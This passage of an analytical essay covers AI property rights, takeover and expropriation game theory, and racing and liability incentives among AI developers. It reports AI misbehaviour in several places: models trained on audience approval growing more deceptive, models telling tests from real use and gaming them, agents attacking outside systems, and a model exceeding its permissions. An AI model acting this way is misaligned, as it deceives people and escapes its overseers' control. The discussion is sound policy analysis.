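Writers who take the danger seriously disagree about how likely it is. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic institutions under AGI as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects that people will keep handing more decisions to AIs and so lose control by default, even if each AI is aligned with its user and developer.

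*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues for waiting for clearer signs, since a gradual problem leaves time to respond and better AI could help. Waiting is reasonable for losses that voters can reverse, but not for the loss of the vote itself or of the power to tax. The critique also suggests using taxes on AI to fund universal basic capital, which governments could do early. With a limit on spending, as Trammell and Patel suggest, nobody would depend on a new transfer each year. People would still depend on the state to enforce their ownership since, as Kulveit points out, most property is an entry in a database.

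## Whether property rights and trade would protect people from more capable AIs

A pensioner who lives on dividends needs other people to respect her ownership of her shares, even though she no longer makes anything they want. If AIs ran the economy, everyone who lived on income from property would depend on the AIs in the same way. In *Prefer law to values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argues that this arrangement could work even if AIs didn't share people's values.

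Hanson would choose future robots the way most people would choose a country to retire in. Retirees would look for low prices and safety from theft, and wouldn't check how the residents answer surveys about their values. While robots are about as capable as people, he wants them to be productive partners who obey the law. Once they are far more capable, in his view, people mainly need them to respect property. He thinks people could prosper for a long time if robots used the same law to keep the peace with people as they used among themselves.

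*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects that an AI that wanted above all to please people would do far more for them than one that only traded with them. A commenter on Hanson's post adds that developers who can make robots obey the law could presumably give them other good values. Both points are right if developers can reliably choose an AI's values. Hanson's argument matters most if they can't, but in that case AIs would need their own reason to obey the law.

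### Why Americans don't expropriate Alaska

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi tries to give that reason. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells leading developers training environments, simulated tasks that AI models practise on. Mechanize profits from AI progress, so he has an interest in reassuring answers. But his proposal that AIs should own property and earn wages could make them less profitable to build.

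Assadi estimates that Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution, take all of it and win any war that followed. Each of their residents would get about $3,000. But they would wonder which state was next, and people who expect to lose a business don't invest in it. Assadi thinks this fear protects Alaskans more than the law, their weapons or other Americans' affection do. If AIs owned property, he argues, they would have the same reason not to rob people.

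His main evidence is Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, requisitioned crops and banned private trade. He says in the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. A world war and a civil war caused some of the decline. The Bolsheviks also took property from the people running the farms and factories, whereas people in a fully automated economy might not be running anything.

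The interviewer, Daniel Filan, makes a similar objection: property rights encourage useful work, so AIs might lose little by taking property from people who do none. Assadi replies that AIs will become obsolete too. If the newer two of three AI generations wanted to take people's property because people are useless, the oldest could expect the same treatment once it was outdated, so it might go on strike or demand higher pay. Filan suggests that the strongest AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the freed computers. Assadi answers that the weaker AIs could wreck those computers first, and that small, cheap models may always be the best choice for simple jobs.

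People are safer from this kind of robbery when they own a smaller share of wealth, because AIs have less to gain and a smaller fear of losing their own property is enough to deter them. If AIs own 90% of all wealth and people own 10%, seizing people's property and splitting it equally makes each AI 11% richer. That is a bad bet for an AI if the seizure adds more than 10 percentage points to its own chance of losing everything later. If people own only 1%, an added risk of one percentage point is enough.

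### Salib and Goldstein's game

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, also want AIs to have property. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they expect AIs to keep the peace because AIs gain from trading with people, whereas Assadi's argument works even if AIs never hire anyone.

Salib and Goldstein begin with present law, under which an AI is its developer's property. If an AI has goals of its own, the developer has good reason to delete or retrain it, because time it spends on those goals earns the developer nothing. The AI has good reason to resist, and police and soldiers would probably help the developer. Neither side can make a binding promise to leave the other alone. Salib and Goldstein treat people as one player and AIs as another, and use made-up numbers for what each side gets.

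| | People attack | People don't attack |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| AIs don't attack | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

An AI that expects people to attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by staying peaceful. If it expects peace, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same is true for people, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. The result assumes that attacking yields more than defending. The game would be different if AIs were too weak to win, or if both sides expected to be ruined.

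A law against deleting AIs might not be enough to stop the fighting. Suppose people still make the AIs work for them but treat them better. The AIs must get more than the 1,000 they could get by fighting, and people must keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. If a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, people could give the AIs 1,500 of that and keep 3,500. But if it were worth only 3,999, no division would meet both conditions, although the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. The AIs would also doubt a promise of better treatment, because people would profit from breaking it.

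Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue when they are harmed. An AI might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Without courts, whichever side performs second can take what it was promised and give nothing back. In their example, an honest exchange gives each side 3, but cheating gives the cheat 5 and the victim 0, so nobody trades and each side gets 1. If a court makes cheats pay damages, cheating yields only 2, and both sides prefer to keep their promises because an honest exchange gives them 3.

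In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI could gain 5,000 by attacking, and a single trade worth 3 to each side is too little to deter it. But the AI can attack only once, whereas trade can continue, and after 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001. They conclude that both sides then do best by trading peacefully, and that further trade makes peace more attractive.

### How much trust and patience peace requires

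Even if AIs have rights, the game has two stable outcomes. Both sides trade if they expect peace and attack if they expect war. Salib and Goldstein argue that the larger gains from peace should lead both sides to choose it. Readers can use their numbers to calculate how likely a side must think an attack is before attacking becomes its better choice.

| Exchanges expected | Value of trade to each side | Peace fails if a side thinks the chance of attack is above |
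|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 1,800 | 5,400 | 29% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 80% |

When trade is worth barely more than seizure, even slight suspicion of the other side makes attacking the better choice. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant AIs rights while they are still weak. People would give up profits they could have kept by force, which would be a believable sign that they meant to cooperate.

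Their calculation also leaves out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than immediate ones. In a footnote, they suggest that including it would generally just require more exchanges for trade to be worth more than attacking. But if each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, less than the 5,000 from attacking. A 0.1% chance at each exchange that trade will end for good has the same effect. The model also keeps the gain from attacking fixed at 5,000, although trade would make people richer and give an attacker more to take.

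A known end date for trade would be even worse. If both sides knew that people would have nothing left to sell after a certain exchange, the AIs would prefer to attack shortly before it. People would expect this and attack earlier, which would give the AIs a reason to attack earlier than that. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their peaceful outcome requires a game with no fixed end.

There is evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. However, the people in these studies weren't dealing with partners who would soon be able to do everything without them.

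### What people would still have to sell

Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails once people have nothing to offer. People could sell land and other resources only until AIs had bought what they wanted. After that, peace would depend on AIs still wanting human labour.

Like Noah Smith, Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, so their argument depends on which resource AIs are short of. In their example, an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers may pay people to look after its servers if it is short of chips. If it is short of energy, which people also need, it would do better to take the world's power supply and let people starve. Salib and Goldstein hope that a very capable AI would end the energy shortage by building fusion reactors.

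A powerful AI might rob people even if it benefits from trading with them. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, whose author later became more optimistic, starts from the rule that such an AI would take a person's property if it was worth more, after the cost of taking it, than anything the person might produce with it. Suppose a woman owns land worth $500,000 to an AI, and trading with her saves the AI $1,000 a year. At 5% interest, that trade is worth $20,000, so the AI gains by robbing her unless doing so costs it more than $480,000. Fear of punishment or war would then protect her far more than her usefulness does.

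AIs might lose a lot by going to war with people. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side would have an even chance of winning. If the winner took what remained, each side could expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave them more. But if AIs had a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 5% of resources, they could expect about 90% from fighting and people about 5%. Both sides would still gain from a deal, but the AIs would have no reason to leave people with more than about 10%.

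People could improve their position by giving AIs more to lose from attempting a takeover. Salib and Goldstein suggest an imperfect off switch, or a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. The chip system could deter an AI that needs new chips, but people would have to keep it secret or secure from AIs that might be running the chip factories.

### Property rights for AIs only

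AIs might protect property among themselves and exclude people. This would worry any AI that expects to become obsolete if it thought the rule was that those who are no longer useful lose their property, but not if it thought the rule was only that biological beings can't own property.

Assadi doubts that AIs would naturally unite against people. Most divisions between groups don't lead to war, and AIs could just as easily form alliances that include people. He thinks denying AIs rights would sharpen the division by giving them a shared grievance like that of slaves.

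He also doubts that AIs could act as a single group. Even perfectly rational parties fail to agree when they can't reveal their strength without losing an advantage, or can't bind themselves to keep a promise. AIs might share their internal code to prove their honesty, but neural networks are hard to interpret, even for the AIs themselves. They might jointly build another AI to enforce an agreement, but one of them could hide a weakness in it. These are good reasons to expect imperfect cooperation, but that may be enough for AIs to take people's property, as it was for the colonists who drove people off their land.

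A single dominant AI would have no other AIs to frighten. Assadi gives only a 5% to 10% chance to an explosion in which AI rapidly improves its own software, which is the usual explanation of how one AI might get far ahead. If one AI does become dominant and human labour is also worthless, neither his argument nor Salib and Goldstein's gives the AI a reason to leave people alone.

Filan also points out in the AXRP interview that people kill pigs without worrying about the example they set for future AIs. Assadi replies that most people have never thought about such AIs, while AIs will know that more capable ones are coming. He adds that people can't make deals with most animals because animals don't understand offers. An ice cream seller on a beach doesn't understand how Amazon works but does understand trade, and Amazon leaves the seller's property alone. The comparison is less reassuring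 than it sounds, because courts and police that Amazon doesn't control protect the seller.

### Historical cases of expropriation

Assadi finds one plausible case in which a stronger group profited from taking everything. In the early 1800s, British colonists in Tasmania killed many Aboriginal people in a short war and sent the few who remained to a penal colony. He believes the colonists couldn't have negotiated because the Aboriginal Tasmanians had no authorities to speak for them. But in 1846 a group of survivors petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had given up their country under an agreement with the governor. If that is true, they could negotiate but couldn't make the colonists honor the agreement. Assadi also writes that the population died out, but its descendants still live in Tasmania.

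He treats the case as a warning about sudden contact between very unequal societies that share no legal system. AIs that develop gradually inside human companies and courts would be in a different position. The distinction is reasonable, but the Cherokees had treaties with the United States and had adopted the farming methods its government promoted, and Andrew Jackson's administration still stripped them of their land. Assadi argues that this hurt Americans too, because other tribes then took American offers less seriously and the wars became more costly.

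Taking the Cherokees' land didn't destroy settlers' trust in their own property. They went on buying and selling land, including land that had belonged to the Cherokees. Slave states likewise protected white people's property for generations while denying enslaved people the right to own anything. Both cases suggest that insiders' property can stay secure even when outsiders' isn't, as long as everyone knows who the outsiders are.

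Expropriation does more damage when the victims have close economic ties to everyone else. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the wealth of merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants couldn't recover their loans to the people it imprisoned, so they became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general. But people who lived on rent and interest would be tied to others mostly as landlords and lenders. An AI that rented land from a person would gain if she lost her property, because the AI could stop paying rent.

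Assadi also points out that conquerors rarely took everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands through British rule, until 1948. Partial expropriation need not cause as much panic as total expropriation, since a business owner who knows she will lose 30% of her profits still has reason to work. His argument therefore gives less reason to expect that people would keep their living standards. AIs could tax all property heavily, including their own, and spend the money on their own goals. A woman who needs $20,000 a year and gets $50,000 from her investments would have only $10,000 left after an 80% tax.

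### Who would enforce the rules

Property rights protect people only to the extent that police and courts enforce them. Salib and Goldstein recognise this when they reject the simplest solution, a contract in which people and AIs promise not to attack each other. Small contracts work because the courts are still there after someone breaks one, but if AIs attacked people and won, no human court would be left to hear the case.

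They argue that law still matters because judges, police and companies mostly follow it, which helps each side predict what the other will do. This holds while people fill those positions or control the AIs that do. If people have already lost some control of the state, a ruling in their favour may have little effect. Hanson's condition helps somewhat, since AIs would want reliable courts for their own disputes, but those courts could still refuse to hear a person's claim.

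### Whether property would make AIs too powerful

Giving AIs property also raises Zvi's worry again that they would out-invest people. Suppose AIs start with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 20% a year while people's grows by 5%. After about 34 years, AIs own half of all wealth. People are then about five times as rich as when they started, but they have much less power to stop the AIs from changing the rules.

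Salib and Goldstein argue that rights make little difference to AIs that people can easily control, or to AIs that could already defeat people with almost no losses, but that they matter for AIs in between. In their model, those AIs would attack soon if they had no rights, so rights would still delay a war even if they eventually made the AIs unstoppable. Salib and Goldstein accept that the later war could be worse, because people might have won the earlier one.

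This answer depends on the claim that war is otherwise nearly certain. If people had, say, a 90% chance of controlling such AIs without granting them property, letting them grow rich could be the larger risk. Salib and Goldstein propose to reduce this risk by attaching duties to the rights. AIs could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve their own abilities without human oversight, and they would have to report how they used computing power. Because the AIs would own property, the threat of fines would give them a reason to comply.

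If giving AIs rights failed to prevent a frightening attack, Salib and Goldstein expect that people would unite and withdraw those rights. That threat could discourage attacks, but AIs that had taken no part would also lose their property. If AIs expected this, they would trust their rights less, and trade would do less to keep the peace.

Rights would also change what developers earn, and Filan asks why anyone would pay to build an AI that could keep its wages. Assadi expects developers to build AIs that want to hand over their earnings, which would reward developers for getting alignment right. Filan replies that a developer who could do that could also make the AI do anything else the developer wanted, and wouldn't need property rights for safety. Assadi agrees this would be true if alignment lasted forever, but he expects the values of later AIs to drift. As a compromise, he suggests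 a developer could own a share of each AI's earnings.

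## Whether competition makes AI developers more careful or less

Developers that sell AI already have a commercial reason to make it do what its users want. Suppose an accounting firm uses AI to process 100,000 invoices a year, and each mistake costs $50 to fix. If the model gets 1% of the invoices wrong, the firm spends $50,000 a year on corrections. Switching to a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes would save it $45,000, so that model's developer can charge more or take the customer from its rival.

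Optimists extend this reasoning to advanced AI, and their idea is sometimes called alignment by default through the market. A company that lets an AI agent make payments wants one that stays within its budget, asks before doing anything irreversible and reports its mistakes. If customers pay for these qualities, developers will compete to provide them. The research behind an obedient payments agent may also help keep far more capable systems under control.

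### What customers can see

This works well for faults that customers notice and pay for, but some of the worst faults may be very rare. Suppose a fault occurs once in a billion tasks and does $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 per task, which may be more than the task's price. But a company that runs 10,000 tasks has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeing the fault. It can't tell whether a developer spent a year removing such faults or did nothing, so it has no reason to pay a careful developer more.

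Better testing could help, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A customer who tries a model for a week is unlikely to find problems that specialist testers miss.

Even a customer who knew about every fault would have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. A fraudster who wants 10,000 convincing emails will prefer an AI that follows his instructions to one that refuses. Honest customers may dislike safeguards too. If a filter against cyberattacks also blocks 2% of a security engineer's legitimate questions, she loses time while the benefit goes to strangers.

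Developers sometimes protect people who aren't their customers. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Presumably very few customers asked for these safeguards, so law, reputation or the developers' own convictions probably mattered more than sales.

### Safety spending by AI providers and their customers

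*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models more ordinary failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. One provider sells a language model to several competing agencies. It first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency can add safety training with its own data before competing for travellers. Only the agencies face fines or damage to their reputation when failures occur.

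Competition leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Suppose extra training costs an agency $100,000, saves it $60,000 in accident costs and wins it $70,000 of profit from its rivals. Every agency then buys the training. Once they all have it, none has won customers from the others, so each agency is $40,000 worse off, although travellers get a safer chatbot.

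Tsoy's formulas show how strong this effect can be. An agency that lowers its own accident costs gains more than the industry as a whole does, by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

where m is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their services are. With five agencies and a γ of 0.8, the factor is about 3.7. If doubling the amount of safety data halves the accidents, each agency ends up with about 1.9 times as much safety training as would maximise the industry's profit.

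However, more competitors don't necessarily bring more safety. With five agencies instead of two, each has fewer customers and so gains less from preventing accidents. In the same example, going from two agencies to five lowers each one's level of safety training by about 20%. This level is still higher than the one that would maximise the industry's total profit.

The provider's safety training helps every agency at once, but the provider gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a safer model would cost $3 million to produce and be worth $1 million to each of five agencies. If the provider can collect 40% of that $5 million through higher fees, it earns $2 million and loses $1 million overall. The agencies would gain by paying for the model together, but each negotiates separately. Tsoy concludes that the provider may invest too little in safety training.

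Adding rival providers doesn't solve this. In an extension of the model, rivals lower fees but leave safety investment unchanged, because the agencies' better alternatives don't change how much another unit of safety is worth. Agencies that use a free open-weight model generally end up with less safety training, since no provider has added any for them.

Tsoy's model supports the optimists' view of mistakes that businesses have to pay for. But Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks. Tsoy also assumes that more safety training never makes an AI model less useful, which excludes cases like the security engineer's blocked questions.

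### When models learn from what wins

A business can also profit from misleading its customers if they don't find out. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether AI learns to do this when its only reward is winning an audience. They had two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, write sales pitches from real Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

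For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. Another AI, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 people with different life stories, who each commented on both messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the message the majority preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

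The table shows how models trained with text feedback performed on products, candidates and articles they hadn't trained on. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%. A stronger AI, GPT-4o, judged which messages were false or misleading.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | False or misleading before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
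| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |

One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone although the product description didn't mention the material. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Harmful messages became more common in nine of the ten comparisons across both models and all the behaviours they measured. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate and also won more often.

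The increase in Llama's misleading pitches may be noise. GPT-4o checked each set of messages three times, and in two of those checks it found the same rate of misleading pitches before and after training. The increase in Qwen's false posts is more convincing, because they nearly tripled in every check. The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure is a gain in win rate, and the two come from different training runs. In the run with the 6.3-point gain, deception rose by 5.7%.

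El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and education instead of life stories. On average, misleading pitches still rose by 18% and populist rhetoric by 19%, but false election claims did not increase, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

The trained Llama was also more persuasive to people: human participants preferred its product description in 56% of 925 comparisons. But neither they nor the simulated customers received the product. A real buyer who finds that the case isn't silicone can return it, leave a bad review or complain to a regulator. The experiment is therefore good evidence about claims that buyers can't check, but much weaker evidence about markets where buyers soon learn the truth.

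A company in the supply chain can also refuse to help. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model through the company's service, its system rejected the election material. They met no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media.

### Why two careful companies may both hurry

Competition can also make developers less careful by rewarding whoever finishes first. Suppose two companies are racing for a prize worth 100, and a disaster would leave both with nothing. If both are careful, the chance of disaster is 5% and each is equally likely to win, so each expects 47.5. If both hurry, the chance of disaster is 20% and each expects 40. If only one hurries, the chance of disaster is 12% and the company that hurries wins 80% of the time, so it expects 70.4 and its careful rival expects 17.6.

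This is a prisoner's dilemma, like Salib and Goldstein's game between people and AIs. Whatever its rival does, each company does better by hurrying. Both therefore hurry, even though neither has misjudged the danger and each one's expected payoff would be 7.5 higher if both were careful. If a disaster would also cause a loss of 10,000 for everyone else, hurrying raises everyone else's expected loss from 500 to 2,000, but neither company takes this into account.

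The result depends on how much hurrying helps a company win. If it raised the chance of winning only from 50% to 53%, a company that hurried against a careful rival would have an expected payoff of 46.6, and both companies would stay careful.

In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed a one-off race and found that the value of arriving first can lead developers to sacrifice safety. Real developers can watch each other and change speed, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that do this. In the model, safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than AI can at full speed. There is no danger as long as the leading company's AI stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that limit, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both companies' profits.

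Fudenberg and Koh compare racing with a strategy they call pacing. Under pacing, a company that is behind races, while the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond the safety limit and waits for its rival or safety research to catch up. Companies that are level slow down together unless they are already too far beyond the limit. If one races instead, the other does too, so the first gains little lead and both face more danger.

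They find that the companies race when the risk of disaster is low. When the risk is high, racing forever is no longer stable, but pacing is. At risk levels in between, the companies can end up doing either. The one-off game shows the same pattern when the risks change and everything else stays the same. Each pair of numbers gives a company's expected outcome from being careful and from hurrying.

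| Risk if one hurries | Risk if both hurry | If the rival is careful | If the rival hurries | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 20% | 47.5 or 70.4 | 17.6 or 40 | Both hurry |
| 45% | 65% | 47.5 or 44 | 11 or 17.5 | Both hurry or both are careful |
| 45% | 85% | 47.5 or 44 | 11 or 7.5 | Both are careful |

In the middle row, each company does best by copying its rival, so a credible promise to be careful can change the outcome. The companies act on the risks they believe in, so if the true risks are those in the last row but both companies believe those in the first, both will still hurry.

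Self-interest may also restrain companies only when the risk is higher than most people would accept. Suppose two companies' profits would grow by 20% a year if both raced and by 10% if both stayed within the safety limit. If the danger is constant once they pass the limit, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that both companies earn more by racing unless the risk of disaster exceeds about 10% a year. Even if they cooperated perfectly, they could still choose to run a 9% annual risk. The model leaves out losses to other people, and companies that counted those losses would be more careful.

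Secrecy makes pacing harder because a company that can hide its most capable AI for six months before releasing it can build a six-month lead before its rival reacts. The longer the delay, the more a company gains by starting to race. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain but doesn't guarantee it. In one version of the model, racing can remain stable even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as AI can advance.

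### How much the prize adds to the danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan estimates how much of a race comes from the prize for winning and how much from the danger that developers impose on each other. Gan models three developers over the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a catastrophe at any one developer destroys the value of all three. The more computing power they put into making AI more capable, the sooner they finish, but the less time safety researchers have to learn.

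Finishing a month earlier is worth about 0.25% to a developer because its profits arrive sooner, and another 2.5% because it is more likely to win the commercial prize. A developer that waits a month therefore loses 2.75%. But waiting alone removes only a third of the danger that a month's delay by all three developers would remove. So it will wait only if a month's delay by all three would reduce the accumulated danger by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule, all three wait together and none falls behind the others, so a reduction of 0.25% is enough.

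| | Reduction in danger needed to justify a month's delay | Computing power used to advance AI | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Each counts all the danger it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The race takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and a 6% risk under the common rule. Removing the advantage of speed closes 91% of the gap in risk, but it would account for only 39% of the gap if developers already counted all the danger they add. The advantage of speed and the failure to count that danger reinforce each other, so their shares depend on which is removed first. Gan averages the two orders and attributes 65% of the gap to the advantage of speed. This average falls to 44% if the risk at full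 speed is 25% instead of 75%.

These figures describe a scenario, and Gan doesn't present them as a forecast. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios. Gan also assumes that racing developers put half their computing power into advancing AI, then sets the advantage of speed at a value that produces this behaviour. The model therefore can't show that commercial rivalry makes real developers move fast. For a race shorter than about 13 months, no value of that advantage produces the assumed behaviour.

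The benefit of waiting also depends on what safety researchers learn in the meantime. If they learned nothing, delay would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous AI, and in Gan's main scenario even a common rule wouldn't slow development.

More rivals make the race more dangerous. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four. With each additional rival, a developer takes into account a smaller share of the danger and has one more company to take the prize from. More developers also mean lower prices for customers, so a government that breaks up a dominant developer could make AI cheaper but also make the race more dangerous.

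One developer's restraint helps much less than a rule for everyone. If one of the three developers slows to the pace the rule would set, the other two cut their research from 50% of computing power to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is only 27% of the reduction the rule would bring. Restraint by one developer would still matter, because a fall of 18 percentage points is very large.

Gan also finds that developers would slow to the coordinated pace if each immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, because nobody could get ahead. In practice, developers delay publication and keep some research private, and foreign rivals read what they publish. Gan's model mainly covers the danger of AI escaping control, so it leaves out the help that publication might give criminals.

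### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic probably made the promise out of conviction or concern for its reputation, since customers gain little from a developer's promise to pause. It most likely dropped the promise because of competition.

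Anthropic's new policy partly resembles Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, in which a company that is behind keeps racing. But in their strategy, companies that are level slow down together, whereas if several developers were close together and all followed Anthropic's policy, none would pause.

Axios reported in August that OpenAI had stopped part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked another company's systems. In September OpenAI went further and paused training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Lost sales are unlikely to be the main reason for the pauses, because the agents had intruded on outsiders rather than failed paying customers. Damage to its reputation, fear of legal consequences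 and genuine alarm are all more plausible, but the public record doesn't show how much each contributed.

The simple racing game doesn't predict such pauses, but Fudenberg and Koh's model can explain them. If an incident convinces a company that the risk is much higher than it thought, slowing down can become its best choice even while others continue. The optimists can reasonably cite this as support, but the company learned about the risk only after outsiders had suffered some of the harm.

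Customers probably mattered more when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions. A bank that asks an agent to check one account doesn't want it to open others, so here the customer's interest and the public's largely coincide. But a developer can still use a withheld model internally. If it does, rivals and the public know less about how capable its AI is, which is what makes pacing difficult in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

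In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists also asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for it. A company has good reason to want pacing if it fears disaster but would fall behind by slowing down alone, or if, as critics of the proposal point out, it wants protection from new competitors. Companies give up little by supporting a limit that hasn't taken effect, so these statements are weak evidence of conviction.

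A promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company is stronger evidence, because it exposes the developer's secrets. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic made this promise and that Altman said OpenAI would match it. If the evaluators could tell rivals how capable each company's unreleased AI is, they would also reduce the secrecy that encourages racing.

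On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it calls for each company to have internal safety controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. It is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Most risk management was already voluntary. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, while only a few governments had begun to make such practices legal requirements. Companies that break the accord risk their reputations, and perhaps their relations with the US government, but it doesn't make carelessness illegal.

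Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each developer still gains as much from moving faster. But it could make the race safer. In the model, if all three developers raised the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though they would race faster. If a common rule also limited their speed, the risk would fall to 4%. The accord doesn't specify how much developers must devote to safety, so the benefit depends on what the auditors demand and whether companies comply.

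Competition law can also hinder coordination. It exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and an agreement to slow AI development could look like a cartel. Gan notes that even the companies' regular meetings to set safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. US guidance allows authorities to weigh the benefits of joint research and standards against the harm to competition, but a company's lawyers might still advise against a private agreement to slow down. A government limit that applied to every developer would avoid much of this problem.

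The accord also doesn't require developers to publish what their auditors find. If developers keep the results private, a customer choosing between two models still won't know which developer was more careful.

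## Whether liability and insurance can make developers pay for the risks they create

If courts make developers pay for the harm they cause, developers have a financial reason to be careful even when customers can't tell which of them are. Suppose an AI agent has a 2% chance each year of doing $500 million of damage to strangers, and a safeguard costing $6 million would cut the chance to 0.5%. A developer that never pays for the damage saves $6 million by skipping the safeguard. If it has to compensate the victims, the safeguard cuts its expected bill from $10 million to $2.5 million, so it is worth buying. A second safeguard costing $3 million would not be worth buying, because it could save at most the remaining $2.5 million.

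Liability makes developers pay for the harm their systems cause to others. A developer then has reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and regulators don't have to identify those precautions. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, considers this a large advantage because developers understand their own systems better than regulators do.

### What victims have to prove

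Under US law, victims generally have to prove that the developer was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care. Weil compares this with a road accident. A court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a court would ask whether a developer ran the usual safety tests, but probably not whether it should have released the model at all. A developer that followed standard practice would then owe nothing, even if its engineers expected the safeguards to fail.

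Weil would apply strict liability to powerful AI. Developers would have to pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful, as people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers already do. Courts could extend the rule by classing the development of powerful AI as "abnormally dangerous", or legislatures could enact it.

Weil answers the objection that this would slow innovation by arguing that if a model is worth more than its risks, customers will pay a price that covers the damages. This is right about benefits to customers, but a model may also help people who never pay for it, for instance through a discovery that anyone can copy. Under strict liability, the developer pays for harm to strangers but earns nothing for helping them, so the rule could hold back some useful work.

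### The limit set by a developer's assets

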